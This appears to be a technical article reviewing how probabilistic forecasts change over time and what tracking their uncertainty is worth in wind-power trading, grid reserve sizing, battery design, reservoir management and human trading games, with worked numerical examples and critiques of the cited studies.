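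Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three kinds of forecaster. More than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved their probabilities 20% more than their uncertainty fell. The same people tended to move their probabilities too much on different events, so this was partly a stable personal trait. The probabilities from an algorithm that predicts baseball games moved slightly too little. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal for sports events after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

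The geopolitical forecasters changed their forecasts too much, while the economic forecasts that Nordhaus studied changed too little. So an owner can't assume that forecasts generally err in one direction, and has to test the specific provider.

Someone choosing between two forecast providers also needs to know which reacts first, and average scores don't always show this. In an example from *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026), Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team an 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% chance of winning, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the home team wins, their average squared errors are identical, although Alice reaches each new estimate one quarter earlier. When Beuoy instead has the two bet against each other at every update, starting with $50 each, Bob loses $9.45 to Alice whichever team wins.

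### How much movement to expect

Two correctly updated sequences of forecasts can start at the same probability and change at very different times. *Probability Paths* gives an example from Australia, where a forecast that starts at a 35% chance of rain a week ahead changes considerably from day to day in summer but hardly changes in winter until just before the target date.

*Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time* models this with hidden pieces of news Z₁, …, Z_T, which are normally distributed with mean zero. The event happens if their sum plus a constant γ is at least zero, so the forecast at time t is

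pₜ = P(γ + Z₁ + … + Z_T ≥ 0 | Z₁, …, Zₜ).

The forecast probability is always a martingale between 0 and 1, and the variances of the daily news terms, the Z's, determine when it moves. Suppose the news is independent from day to day and the chance of rain is 35% with seven days to go. If each day's news has the same variance, the forecast typically moves to about 50% or 21% on the first day. If the first day's news has only a tenth of the variance of each later day's, the forecast typically moves to about 39% or 31%.

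The model learns these variances from past forecasts and can let them depend on the season or the place. The researchers fitted it to 10,000 Australian rain forecasts and tested it on 10,000 later ones. They also tested it on the second halves of basketball games. Its simulated paths had more accurate averages and total movement than those of a neural network, a set of linear regressions and the MMFE. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the model's formula guarantees both properties, while the regressions and the network have no such guarantee. Interval coverage is a fairer comparison. On the sixth day of the rain forecasts, the model's 50% intervals contained the actual forecast 51% of the time, compared with 65% to 71% for the other three methods.

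A wind farm's owner could fit the same model to the chance of producing less than 40 MWh. The model would show how much that chance is likely to change before the last trade, but it takes the provider's probabilities as given, so the owner would have to test them first.

### Language models

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested six small open language models on 1,613 pairs of a news item and a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability with and without the news, and the change was compared with the change in the site's crowd forecast, not with the outcome. The models' changes were too small, and their direction (up, down or none) matched the crowd's in only 21% to 35% of cases. When asked only for the direction, the best model matched the crowd in 49%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the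 models, since the crowd had seen everything published since the question opened and the models usually saw one item, though giving them all the collected items didn't help. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results can't be extended to the far stronger models of 2026. A test of movement against uncertainty reduction would suit those stronger models well, because it needs only their own successive forecasts and no crowd forecast.

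## Simulated decisions with charges for shortfall

Correctly updated forecasts may not help a wind farm's owner earn more. To estimate the gain from tracking changes in forecast uncertainty, Tankov and Tinsi simulated two wind producers, only one of whom tracked them. They report that this producer earned about 5% more, but their parameters suggest that little of the gain came from avoiding imbalances.

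### Two producers and four trades

Both producers sell energy for delivery at noon. They trade at noon the day before, at 6 pm, at midnight and at 6 am, each time a new wind forecast arrives. Let φ₀ to φ₃ be the total energy sold after each trade, S₀ to S₃ the prices at those times, S₄ the price at delivery and Y the farm's output. The profit is

Y·S₄ − φ₀(S₁ − S₀) − φ₁(S₂ − S₁) − φ₂(S₃ − S₂) − φ₃(S₄ − S₃) − K|Y − φ₃|.

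The formula values all the output at the final price, then subtracts any price rises the producer missed by selling early. K is the imbalance charge, €10 per MWh of shortfall or surplus. Suppose a producer sells 10 MWh at €40 at noon and doesn't trade again, the price rises to €43, and the farm delivers 8 MWh. The producer receives €400, pays €86 for the missing 2 MWh and pays a €20 charge, which leaves €294. The formula gives the same result, 344 − 30 − 20 = 294.

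Both producers dislike risk. They would value an even chance of €100 or nothing at €38.

Producer A knows the expected wind speed and the current uncertainty V, and uses the fitted wind model in which both change at random. Producer B knows only the expected wind speed and assumes that its volatility is constant. B's model still implies a predictive distribution, although Tankov and Tinsi describe B as using only point forecasts. B has no information about how the width of that distribution changes.

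Tankov and Tinsi worked out each producer's strategy backwards from the last trade, using 200,000 simulated paths of prices and forecasts. For the 6 am trade, they grouped paths with similar prices and forecasts into cells. In each cell, they fitted a linear function for each possible position to estimate its average result, and chose the position with the best estimate. They repeated this for the midnight trade, assuming that the producer would make the best trade at 6 am, and continued back to the first trade. They then ran both strategies on a million new paths generated by A's model.

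| Price trend | Change in price over 24 hours | A's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.27% (not statistically significant) |
| Rising €0.50 per MWh each hour | +€12 | 4.49% |
| Falling €0.50 per MWh each hour | −€12 | 5.15% |

### Equal charges and no trend

The lack of gain in the first row is expected because the spread hardly affects the best position when the charges are equal and the distribution is nearly symmetric. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case of the producer in Tankov and Tinsi's introduction, who faces severe penalties only for falling short.

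When the price has a trend, the best final position depends slightly on the spread of the forecast. If the price rises by €3 in the last six hours, each MWh sold at 6 am earns €3 less than it would have after the rise, so the best final position is the 35% quantile, about 0.39 standard deviations below the median. If the price falls by €3, the best position is the 65% quantile, the same distance above the median.

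But the simulated farm is so predictable that this adjustment is tiny. Its output rises linearly from zero at a wind speed of 3.3 metres per second to full capacity at 25. At the starting forecast of 5.38 metres per second, a farm that can produce at most 1 MWh has an expected output of 0.096 MWh. By 6 am, the standard deviation of its output is about 0.013 MWh if the producer keeps learning at the listed rate until noon, which leaves much of V unresolved, or about 0.035 MWh if all the uncertainty is resolved by noon, as the model requires.

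The spread therefore justifies moving the final position by at most 0.014 MWh. In the simulations where prices had a trend, Tankov and Tinsi allowed positions only in steps of 0.05 MWh, so the producers couldn't make such a small adjustment.

Aïd and colleagues note that the typical error of a six-hour forecast for a single real wind farm can reach 20% of its capacity, compared with 1.3% to 3.5% in this simulation. A windier day and a steeper power curve would make imbalances more expensive and could make the spread more useful.

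### Where the 5% could come from

The producers could take positions far larger than the farm's output. Tankov and Tinsi limited positions to between −1 and 1 MWh without a trend, and to between −5 and 5 MWh with one. The 5 MWh limit is about 50 times the expected output.

A producer with these preferences has a strong reason to use the extra room. If μ is the price trend, σ the hourly price volatility and α the degree of risk aversion, the best speculative position is approximately

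|μ| / (ασ²) = 0.5 / (0.01 × 6²) = 1.4 MWh.

When prices are falling, the producer should sell 1.4 MWh more than the farm is likely to generate and buy the excess back at 6 am. When prices are rising, it should buy first and sell later. Over 18 hours this earns an average of €12.50, while the farm's own output is worth about €4, so most of the profit in the trending cases should come from betting on the price.

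The expected imbalance charge is small by comparison, about €0.11 to €0.28. A 5% gain on a total profit of around €16 is €0.80, so even avoiding every imbalance would not produce it.

The formula for the speculative position does not contain the wind uncertainty either. A and B should therefore bet about the same amount on a trend, and there is little theoretical reason for A to earn 5% more. The gap could come from the numerical approximation, which divides the possible states into 3,375 cells for A and 225 for B. One producer may also have taken more risk. The strategies maximise expected utility, but the table compares average profits, which can be higher for a producer who takes bigger bets. Comparing the certain amounts each producer would accept in place of its profits would avoid this problem.

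The preprint also defines profit inconsistently. The formula for choosing the strategies includes the imbalance charge, but the one for calculating profits in the final test leaves it out. If the code left it out too, the results would not include the benefit of any charges that A avoided. Average profits fell as forecast uncertainty rose, which suggests the charge may have been included. But the simulation also makes prices tend to fall when expected wind rises, and this alone would reduce profits as uncertainty grows. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, *Stochastic optimization with dynamic probabilistic forecasts*, mentions the trading application but gives no percentage gain.

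The simulated trend may also be unrealistically strong. Tankov and Tinsi cite an empirical study that found a constant trend of 0.0433. If the units are the same, the simulated trend of 0.5 is almost 12 times as large. The expected speculative profit rises with the square of the trend, so a trend of 0.0433 would reduce it from €12.50 to about €0.09.

### Separating the schedule from the surprises

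B also leaves out the predictable decline in V, which a fixed schedule could include. Between the first trade and the last, V falls by 37% on average and varies by only about 15% around that average across paths. Comparing A with B therefore mixes the value of knowing the schedule with the value of following the random changes.

Adding a third producer who knew the schedule but didn't track V would separate the two. The following calculation does this, using the earlier charges of €30 per MWh of shortfall and €10 per MWh of surplus. It covers only the last trade and assumes that the producers keep learning at the listed rate until noon.

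| Producer | Error in the assumed standard deviation | Extra imbalance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility (B) | 31% too high | About 2% |
| Fixed schedule | Typically 7–8% too high or too low | About 0.1% |
| Tracks V (A) | None | None |

Nearly all of A's advantage comes from the schedule. (Tankov and Tinsi give B's volatility inconsistently. The table uses the lower of the two possible values, and the higher one would make B's standard deviation 46% too high.)

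Tracking the random part would save more if uncertainty were less predictable. With the values fitted to temperature forecasts, V would vary by about 60% around its schedule by 6 am, and tracking it would reduce the imbalance cost by roughly 2–3%. An energy supplier whose sales depend on temperature might therefore gain more from tracking V than a wind producer would.

A's model generated the test data, so all these figures depend on that model being correct. A real producer would have to estimate V from an ensemble, and errors in that estimate could easily cancel a gain of 0.1%. A more convincing test would run all three strategies on archived forecasts, with the same position limits and unequal charges.

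It would also need realistic prices. In the simulation, price volatility is constant and the producer's trades don't affect prices. *Modeling and optimal strategies in short-term energy markets* (2021), a thesis that includes the wind-trading application, also develops a model in which prices result from trading between several producers with uncertain renewable output. Volatility in that model depends on the time left, and prices are correlated with renewable forecasts. If a weather front makes every wind producer in a region less certain of its output, they may all want to buy at once, and A's protection may cost more than in the simulation.

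### Spreading trades over time

Aïd and colleagues use a squared penalty, which makes the forecast's spread irrelevant to the trading rule, so their formula is a useful baseline. Suppose news raises a company's expected demand by 10 MWh with ten hours left. If the company's trades barely affect the price and the penalty is strong, then under the formula it buys about 1 MWh more per hour until delivery, whether the news also widened or narrowed the forecast's spread.

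If the price has no trend, the company's trading rate is a martingale, meaning that its expected future rate equals today's rate and only news changes it. A company whose day-ahead position already makes its expected marginal cost equal to the market price therefore has no reason to trade until news arrives. The speculation that dominates the trending cases in Tankov and Tinsi's experiment does not occur here.

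Aïd and colleagues then allow sudden jumps in the demand forecast and the price, for example after a large error in a wind forecast. If upward and downward price jumps don't cancel out, the company can expect the price to move in one direction, so it may start trading immediately, even from a balanced position.

They also add a delay for power stations, so the company must decide how much to generate some time before delivery. Without a price trend, its average position still grows in a straight line, but more slowly after that decision.

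### The value of the next forecast

*Optimal trading policies for wind energy producer* examines how long a producer should wait for better forecasts before selling. It rules out speculation by small producers, who can sell their output but can't buy energy back. They have a reason to sell early because forward prices tended to fall as delivery approached, but waiting gives them a later forecast, which reduces the charge for delivering the wrong amount.

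In the earlier example, waiting from noon until 6 am saved the owner €127 when most of the news came early and €11 when most of it came late. If the owner must sell everything at one of those two times, selling at noon is better only if it earns a premium of more than about €3 per MWh in the first case, or about €0.30 in the second.

The paper's forecasts come from an independent company that updated them every six hours between December 2011 and March 2015. For one French wind farm, the variance of the forecast error more than 120 hours ahead was larger than the variance of the output itself, so a producer gained nothing from forecasts that early. Closer to delivery, the paper measures the remaining uncertainty by

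θ = 0.309² + 0.182 × (e^(0.00885h) − 1),

where h is the number of hours left. The first term is uncertainty that no forecast removes before delivery.

This formula gives 0.138 at 24 hours and 0.105 at six hours, so the updates in between remove only about a quarter of the uncertainty. Even a forecast issued just before delivery would leave 0.095, or 69% of the 24-hour value. The farm is therefore closer to the late-news case, and a fairly small premium could justify selling early.

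The fitted function is the same every day, so the producer can calculate the average benefit of waiting but can't tell whether tonight's update will be unusually informative. A producer who knew that a front would pass before 6 am might wait that night and sell early on others.

### Large profits in a German simulation

Ben Hammouda and colleagues tested their trading strategy on a much larger scale, for all wind output in the German grid region run by Amprion. The trader starts with nothing sold and can trade for almost 23 hours, until five minutes before a one-hour delivery period. The researchers set the same imbalance charge for surpluses and shortfalls, equal each day to the highest price in the trader's forecast.

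The strategy was compared with two benchmarks on 30 randomly chosen days. The first is a trader who sells the amount of output in the day-ahead forecast at a constant rate and ignores prices. The second is a trader who knows all future prices and output.

| Comparison | Average gain per day | Median gain per day | Days with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed strategy over constant-rate selling | €737,459 | €333,676 | 28 of 30 |
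| Perfect foresight over computed strategy | €111,179 | €93,016 | 30 of 30 |

The constant-rate trader is a weak benchmark because it doesn't respond to prices or output. The price data also gave the computed strategy an unusual advantage. Continuous intraday prices weren't publicly available, so Ben Hammouda and colleagues used hourly day-ahead prices instead. They treated the price for 3 am delivery as the 3 am price of the contract they were simulating, and the price for 7 pm delivery as its 7 pm price.

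Night-time and evening energy are different products, and their prices often differ for predictable reasons. A real trader can't buy cheap energy for 3 am and deliver it at 7 pm without storing it, but the simulated trader can buy a contract at the night price and sell that same contract at the evening price.

Under their cost formula, when the price is €30 above the value of keeping another MWh, the best rate of sale is 30/0.02 = 1,500 MW, which earns €22,500 an hour after trading costs. If the trader's limits allowed such rates, a typical gap of about €36 throughout the trading period would be enough to earn the whole average gain of €737,459.

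The trader also received information it couldn't have had in advance. Its price forecast for each moment was an average of the previous hour's prices, but the method used the entire day's forecast to calculate the strategy before trading began. Ben Hammouda and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore isn't a full test on unseen data. They also estimated the model's parameters from a period that included the test days. The output forecast, however, was a genuine day-ahead forecast.

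They suggest the €111,179 gap to perfect foresight is a rough upper limit on what better forecasts could add. The gap includes the value of knowing both prices and output, so information about the spread of output alone would be worth less. The experiment doesn't measure how much less, because none of its traders adjusts to changes in the forecast spread.

A separate experiment with simulated prices gives another reason for caution about trading profits. Ben Hammouda and colleagues raised the expected number of price jumps from zero to 10 and then 50 a day, and the average profit rose each time. In their model, prices return towards the forecast, and half a jump disappears in about 3.3 hours. A trader can therefore sell after an upward jump and buy back later at a lower price. More uncertainty about prices can thus raise a trader's profit, even though more uncertainty about output makes imbalances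 more likely.

### Better forecasts but fewer choices

A grid operator must decide which power stations to start before knowing how much wind power will be available. It can revise this decision as forecasts improve, which engineers call recommitment. But it has less flexibility later, because some stations need many hours to start. Mansouri and Sioshansi studied this tradeoff in 2022.

Suppose an operator has counted on 50 MWh of wind at noon. At midnight it can start a slow station, which costs €20 per MWh of capacity whether or not the operator needs the energy. At 6 am the operator will know the wind output exactly, but only a fast station can still start, at €60 per MWh. One more MWh from the slow station saves money on average if the chance of needing it is above 20/60, or one third.

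If the midnight forecast is centred on 50 MWh with a standard deviation of 15 MWh, the operator should start 6.5 MWh of slow capacity. The expected cost is €327, compared with €359 if it waits until 6 am to act. If the standard deviation is 5 MWh, it should start only 2.2 MWh. Starting only 2.2 MWh when the standard deviation is 15 MWh would raise the expected cost from €327 to €341, or about 4%.

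The spread matters much more if the fast station can supply only a limited amount. Suppose it can supply at most 10 MWh, and the operator must keep the chance of an uncovered shortage below 1%. On the uncertain night, the operator needs 34.9 MWh of capacity in total, so it must start at least 24.9 MWh of slow capacity at midnight. On the calmer night, it needs 11.6 MWh in total, and the 2.2 MWh of slow capacity that minimises cost is already enough. The operator therefore needs to start 11 times as much slow capacity on the uncertain night, although the expected wind output is the same on both nights.

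### Choosing the size of a battery

A device used for years has to suit both calm and uncertain days. *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts* is about choosing the size of such a device. In closed-loop operation, the operator replans as new information arrives instead of following one plan to the end.

In this example, a battery covers shortfalls below 50 MWh. Each MWh it supplies saves the owner €30, and each MWh of capacity costs €3 per hour of use. For simplicity, the battery is full at the start of every hour. As before, the standard deviation of the forecast is 5 MWh in half of all hours and 15 MWh in the other half.

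| What the designer assumes | Battery size | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 MWh | €120 |
| A constant standard deviation of 11.2 MWh | 14.3 MWh | €63.40 |
| The correct mix of 5 and 15 MWh | 12.9 MWh | €63.10 |

A designer who ignores forecast errors almost doubles the cost, but one who allows for errors and ignores only changes in their spread pays just €0.30 more than necessary. The owner can't resize the battery when a night's forecast becomes more uncertain, so the long-run distribution of errors matters much more than the forecast for any one night.

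Once the battery is installed, the changing spread can become useful again, because the owner may want to charge the battery fully before an uncertain hour. The example leaves out that decision by assuming the battery is always full. If shortfalls tend to last several hours, a real battery may run out, so the designer also needs to know how errors in neighbouring hours are related.

### When following the forecast loses money

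Each change in a forecast can lead the user to make a costly change in plans. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* shows that following the latest distribution is not always best. In its example, a retailer pays to cancel or add to an order and loses money by following distributions that change too much.

The same can happen to the wind farm's owner. Suppose no useful news arrives between noon and 6 am, and the true standard deviation is 10 MWh throughout. Because of noise, the provider states a standard deviation of either 5 or 15 MWh at each update, with equal probability. With the usual charges of €30 and €10, the owner's commitment switches between 46.6 and 39.9 MWh. If each MWh costs €2 to trade after the first commitment, the strategies compare as follows.

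| Strategy | Expected imbalance cost | Expected trading cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every forecast | €134 | €20 | €155 |
| Keep the commitment made at noon | €134 | €0 | €134 |
| Use the correct fixed margin | €127 | €0 | €127 |

(The first row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) An owner who follows every forecast pays 22% more than one who keeps a fixed margin based on past errors. Trading costs account for most of the difference, but some remains even if trading is free, because the stated spread is wrong at the last trade.

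A provider can stabilise its forecasts by smoothing them, which reduces noise but also makes them slower to reflect real changes. Suppose the true standard deviation rises from 5 to 15 MWh at midnight, and the provider issues the average of the old and new values, 10 MWh. The expected CRPS is then 8.74 MWh, about 3% worse than the 8.46 MWh it would have been with the new value.

The owner with a €2 trading cost doesn't lose from this delay, because the smaller adjustment raises the expected imbalance cost by about €5 but saves almost €7 in trading. But an owner who must keep the chance of a shortage below 1% would use the same stabilised forecast to set a reserve of 23.3 MWh instead of 34.9 MWh, and the true chance of a shortage would be 6%.

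Stability doesn't always reduce accuracy, as the improvement in Amazon's demand forecasts showed. But once a provider has removed avoidable errors, further smoothing holds back information that some customers need.

An owner can avoid many needless trades by including the trading cost in the decision, even without a smoother forecast. With a cost of €2 per MWh, the owner would move only between 42.1 and 45.8 MWh, so each switch would require a trade of 3.7 MWh instead of 6.7 MWh. The provider can still send the full distribution to customers who have a strict limit on shortages.

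## Evidence from a trading competition, operators and experiments with people

A live competition avoids two weaknesses of the simulated trading results, because teams cannot use the next day's prices or design their own tests. In the Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition, teams traded the output of the 1.2 GW Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and about 2.4 GW of solar power in the east of England, using real prices but no real money. By 09:20 each day, they had to submit a probabilistic forecast and a bid for every half-hour of the next day, for deliveries from 20 February to 19 May 2024. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025) describe the rules and results in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*.

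### The best bid in the competition

Let x be the energy a team sold for a half-hour, D the day-ahead price, S the imbalance price and Y the portfolio's output. The team's revenue was

xD + (Y − x)(S − 0.07(Y − x)).

The 0.07 is the team's own effect on the imbalance price, which the organisers estimated from British data. Each missing MWh raised the price the team paid by £0.07 per MWh, and the higher price applied to the whole shortfall. The extra cost therefore grew with the square of the imbalance, from £7 for 10 MWh to £700 for 100 MWh.

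Now let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the output, and d the expected difference D − S. The expected revenue is

E[YS] + xd − 0.07(σ² + (μ − x)²).

Selling one more MWh changes this by about d + 0.14(μ − x). The best bid makes that change zero:

x = μ + d/0.14 ≈ μ + 7.14d.

The variance lowers expected revenue but doesn't affect the bid, so this is another case of certainty equivalence. A link between output and the imbalance price doesn't affect the bid either, because E[YS] doesn't contain x.

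Suppose a team expects 400 MWh of output and a day-ahead price £3 above the imbalance price. It should sell 421 MWh, whether the standard deviation of its forecast is 50 or 100 MWh. The uncertainty reduces its expected revenue by £175 in the first case and £700 in the second, while selling the extra 21 MWh adds £32.

The spread could still help a team predict prices. If imbalance prices tend to be high when wind forecasts across the country are uncertain, a wide forecast is a reason to lower d and sell less.

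### How forecast rank and revenue were related

Sixty-six teams took part and 24 finished. The organisers ranked forecasts by pinball score, an error measure for quantiles in which lower scores are better. Its average over evenly spaced quantiles is roughly half the CRPS.

| Team | Pinball score (MWh) | Forecast rank | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 1 | 88.88 | 1 |
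| UI BUD | 23.18 | 2 | 88.07 | 4 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 3 | 88.29 | 2 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 4 | 88.18 | 3 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 6 | 85.71 | 13 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | 12 | 87.64 | 7 |

The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 among the 24 finishers. Among the more accurate forecasters, a score 1 MWh lower was associated with about £180,000 more revenue (95% interval £110,000 to £250,000). Some of this association may reflect general competence, since a team that builds good forecasts may also trade well.

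Trading strategy explains some of the exceptions. LSEG earned about £2 million less than teams with similar forecasts, while Ihubex used price forecasts to finish five places higher in trading than in forecasting.

According to Browell and colleagues, a team that knew the output exactly and sold that amount would have earned £92.0 million, about £3 million more than the winner. A team that also knew the prices would have earned £105.2 million. Better price forecasts could therefore have raised revenue by more than better output forecasts, although the price difference was very hard to predict.

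GEB, the third-placed trading team, used the formula above, as Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*. For each half-hour of the day, the team averaged the price difference over the previous two months, multiplied the average by 7.14 and added the result to its forecast of expected output.

The team had trained 808 models to build full distributions of wind and solar output for the forecasting prize. For trading, it trained a separate model to minimise the squared error, which yields a forecast of the mean. When Pu and colleagues reran their final method on the competition period, the strategies produced these results:

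| Bid | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Median output | 87.62 |
| Mean output | 87.63 |
| Mean output plus 7.14 times the average price difference | 88.00 |

Nearly all the gain came from the price difference. More complex time-series forecasts of that difference earned only £87.62 million to £87.76 million, probably because they reacted to noise. The team's strategy also beat the median bid by 0.43% in a separate six-month test on 2023 data.

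Rnt finished second while mostly bidding its median forecast. It used its own AI weather model, so its errors may have differed from those of other wind producers. This matters because a producer that falls short when the others do has to buy power when the price is high.

### What changes under other charges

The results fit the theory, but they could hardly have contradicted it, because the best bid follows from the competition's revenue formula. With the earlier charges of €30 and €10 per MWh, the teams' best bid would have been the 25% quantile of output instead of the mean. Browell and colleagues have published every team's forecasts, so a researcher could rescore them with unequal charges.

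The competition's settlement rule is nevertheless relevant to many European producers. The Nordic countries had two-price rules, which gave wind producers a reason to bid a quantile, but switched to a single imbalance price on 1 November 2021, according to Ea Energy Analyses' *Value of Forecast for a wind power plant Owner* (2022). Ea expects single pricing to become the default in Europe. Under a single price, a risk-neutral producer has less reason to follow the spread when bidding in the day-ahead auction.

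A producer who dislikes risk may still need the spread. The organisers entered their own reference team, quantopia, which sold on average 4% less than the portfolio produced. In its worst 5% of half-hours, quantopia lost an average of £3,431, compared with £4,547 for SVK, but it earned £0.9 million less than SVK overall. The organisers have kept quantopia's method secret, so it is unclear whether it used the spread.

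Teams also submitted only one bid a day and couldn't trade again before delivery. The competition therefore can't show what an owner gains by reacting to a midnight forecast that is three times as wide as the one at 6 pm.

### Reserves sized every day in Belgium

Grid operators have a stronger reason to follow the spread, because they have to limit the chance of running out of reserves. Belgium used to set its reserve requirement once a year. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* proposes setting it every day, using the estimated probability of an imbalance the next day. Elia (2022), the Belgian grid operator, reports that it already does this for the total reserves it needs to restore balance after a disturbance. In 2020 it presented a plan to extend daily sizing to the part of these reserves that is activated automatically.

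Marzano, in *Reserve dimensioning in Europe*, outlines how an operator calculates its reserve. A machine-learning model estimates the distribution of imbalances that forecast errors could cause under the next day's conditions. A simulation of rare events, such as power station and cable failures, gives a second distribution. The operator combines the two and sets the reserve from the total, as in Pinson's description. If the largest possible single failure would exceed that reserve, the operator holds enough to cover that failure instead.

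This minimum can reduce or remove the effect of the forecast's spread on the reserve. In the earlier example of a grid operator, the 1% reserve was 48 MWh on the calm night, when the wind forecast had a standard deviation of 5 MWh, and 58 MWh on the uncertain night, when it was 15 MWh. If the operator could suddenly lose 55 MWh from the largest power station, it would need a reserve of 55 MWh on the calm night and 58 MWh on the uncertain one. If it could lose 60 MWh, it would need 60 MWh on both nights.

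Without the minimum, the gain depends on how much the total uncertainty varies. If the two kinds of night are equally common, the daily reserve averages 53 MWh. A fixed reserve of 53 MWh would raise the average chance of a shortage only from 1% to 1.1%, because most of the uncertainty in this example doesn't come from wind.

The gain can be larger in a real system. *Dynamic Dimensioning of Frequency Containment Reserves* (Janssen, Zocca and colleagues, 2024) modelled the Nordic grid and compared a changing reserve with a fixed one of the same yearly volume. The changing reserve reduced the probability of running short by up to 37%. A 37% reduction would lower a 1% chance to 0.63%. This is a modelling result for the reserves that react first to a change in grid frequency, so it doesn't measure what Elia has saved.

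Elia's method also doesn't show whether an ensemble's spread adds information. N-SIDE, which supplies the software, lists inputs such as forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, temperature and cable flows on its page *Dimensioning of balancing capacity*. A model could estimate each day's uncertainty from the expected output alone, as the mean-based forecasts did. Elia could test this by running the model with and without the ensemble's spread and comparing the reserves needed for the same level of security.

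N-SIDE describes the method as in current use at Elia. Such use still seems to be limited elsewhere, since IEA Wind Task 51's *Annual Report 2025* found persistent gaps between the forecasting needs that companies recognise and what they use in operation. (Task 51 is an international research group on forecasting for renewable energy.)

### Keeping more water in Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, stores drinking water and protects the valley below from floods. Under its old rules, operators had to empty the space reserved for floods after each storm, even if no more rain was coming. Since October 2025, the US Army Corps of Engineers has been able to keep up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) of water in that space when forecasts indicate it is safe.

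Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* describes how the local water agency uses an ensemble of river-flow forecasts to advise the Corps. At least once a day in winter and spring, its software calculates how full the reservoir could get and how high the river could rise across the range of forecasts. The agency recommends a release based on the risk, and the Corps decides.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the reservoir has room for 10,000 acre-feet, a storm is expected to bring 8,000, and the manager accepts at most a 10% chance that the inflow will exceed the room. If the inflow forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 acre-feet, that chance is 2%, so the manager can keep all the water. If the standard deviation is 4,000 acre-feet, the chance is 31%, and the manager has to release about 3,100 acre-feet to bring it down to 10%. A manager who saw only the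 expected inflow would release nothing in either case.

The manager may not have to act at once. If the storm is three days away and the outlet can release 2,000 acre-feet a day, waiting one day still leaves time to release 4,000. A narrower forecast the next day could let the manager keep the water. If the storm is only two days away, waiting a day leaves time to release 2,000 acre-feet.

The Corps tested forecast-based operation from water year 2019 to 2025 before formally adopting it. (A water year starts in October and is named for the year in which it ends.) In water year 2020, the third driest in 127 years, the new approach increased storage by 19%, or more than 11,000 acre-feet, according to Sonoma Water's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The agency believes this water probably kept the reservoir from running dry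 in October 2021.

In water year 2026, the first under the new manual, operators increased storage by 20%. Sonoma Water says operators saved a combined 33,000 acre-feet of water that year at Lake Mendocino and the larger Lake Sonoma, up from 26,000 the year before. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* describes Lake Mendocino as the first reservoir whose Corps manual includes this approach. Agencies are assessing the approach at several other reservoirs in California and one in Washington State.

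These figures compare operation with and without forecasts, so they don't separate the benefit of the ensemble's spread from that of a good point forecast, which could have produced most of the savings by showing that no storm was coming. The formal rules may not depend on the ensemble. According to the draft assessment in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), the Corps would base the extra storage on five-day deterministic forecasts, which give a single value for the flow at each time. The agency's ensemble advice supplements those forecasts.

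A fair test would simulate the same winters under two rules, one using the expected inflow plus a fixed safety margin and the other using the ensemble. Both would have to keep the chance of a flood equally low, because allowing a higher chance of flooding could let either rule save more water.

Sonoma Water also reports that the seven years of trial operation didn't increase flooding downstream. This is reassuring, but seven winters are too few to measure a small risk. If the extra water had a 3% chance of causing a flood each year, there would still be an 81% chance of seven years without one.

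### A trading game with wind forecasts

Operators can build the spread into software, but a trader may have to read it from a chart. IEA Wind Task 36, the predecessor of Task 51, tested this with an online game in 2020. Players traded the output of an offshore wind farm that might shut down because of high winds. In each case, they chose to sell all or half of its output, with the following payoffs.

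| Amount sold | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All | −€5,000 | €5,000 |
| Half | €0 | €2,500 |

If p is the probability of a shutdown, selling everything earns an average of 5,000 − 10,000p euros, and selling half earns 2,500 − 2,500p. The two averages are equal when p is one third, so a player should sell everything when p is lower and half when it is higher.

Players first saw three separate forecasts of wind power and one of wind speed, and made a decision. They then saw percentiles from a 75-member ensemble and could change their decision. In one case, one of the three power forecasts showed a shutdown. A player who counted the forecasts would have estimated the probability of a shutdown at one third, the value at which the two choices are equally good. The ensemble gave a higher probability, so selling half was the better choice.

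*How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 120 players. Final balances were higher with the ensemble, and the range of the middle half was about a third narrower. Players thus made more similar decisions, which could help a company whose traders work in shifts. *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* (Möhrlen and Fleischhut, 2020) describes the rise in income as slight. The two best players earned €27,500 with the ensemble, while the best result without it was €25,000.

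Players changed 18% of their decisions after seeing the ensemble, and 91% of players changed at least one. Möhrlen and Fleischhut say the results agree with earlier psychological research, in which adding uncertainty information to weather forecasts led to better decisions and more trust.

The game doesn't show that players needed more than the expected output. Its payoffs assume that the farm runs either at full power or not at all, so an expected output of 60% of capacity would have meant a 40% chance of a shutdown. The three power forecasts were single model runs, not expected values. The improvement may therefore have come from giving players a probability instead of a few possible outcomes, and a good point forecast could also have provided that probability.

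### Why some players did worse

In an earlier analysis of 105 players, IEA Wind Task 36's *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experiments* (2020) reports that 70% did at least as well with the ensemble as without it. The other 30% did worse with the extra information.

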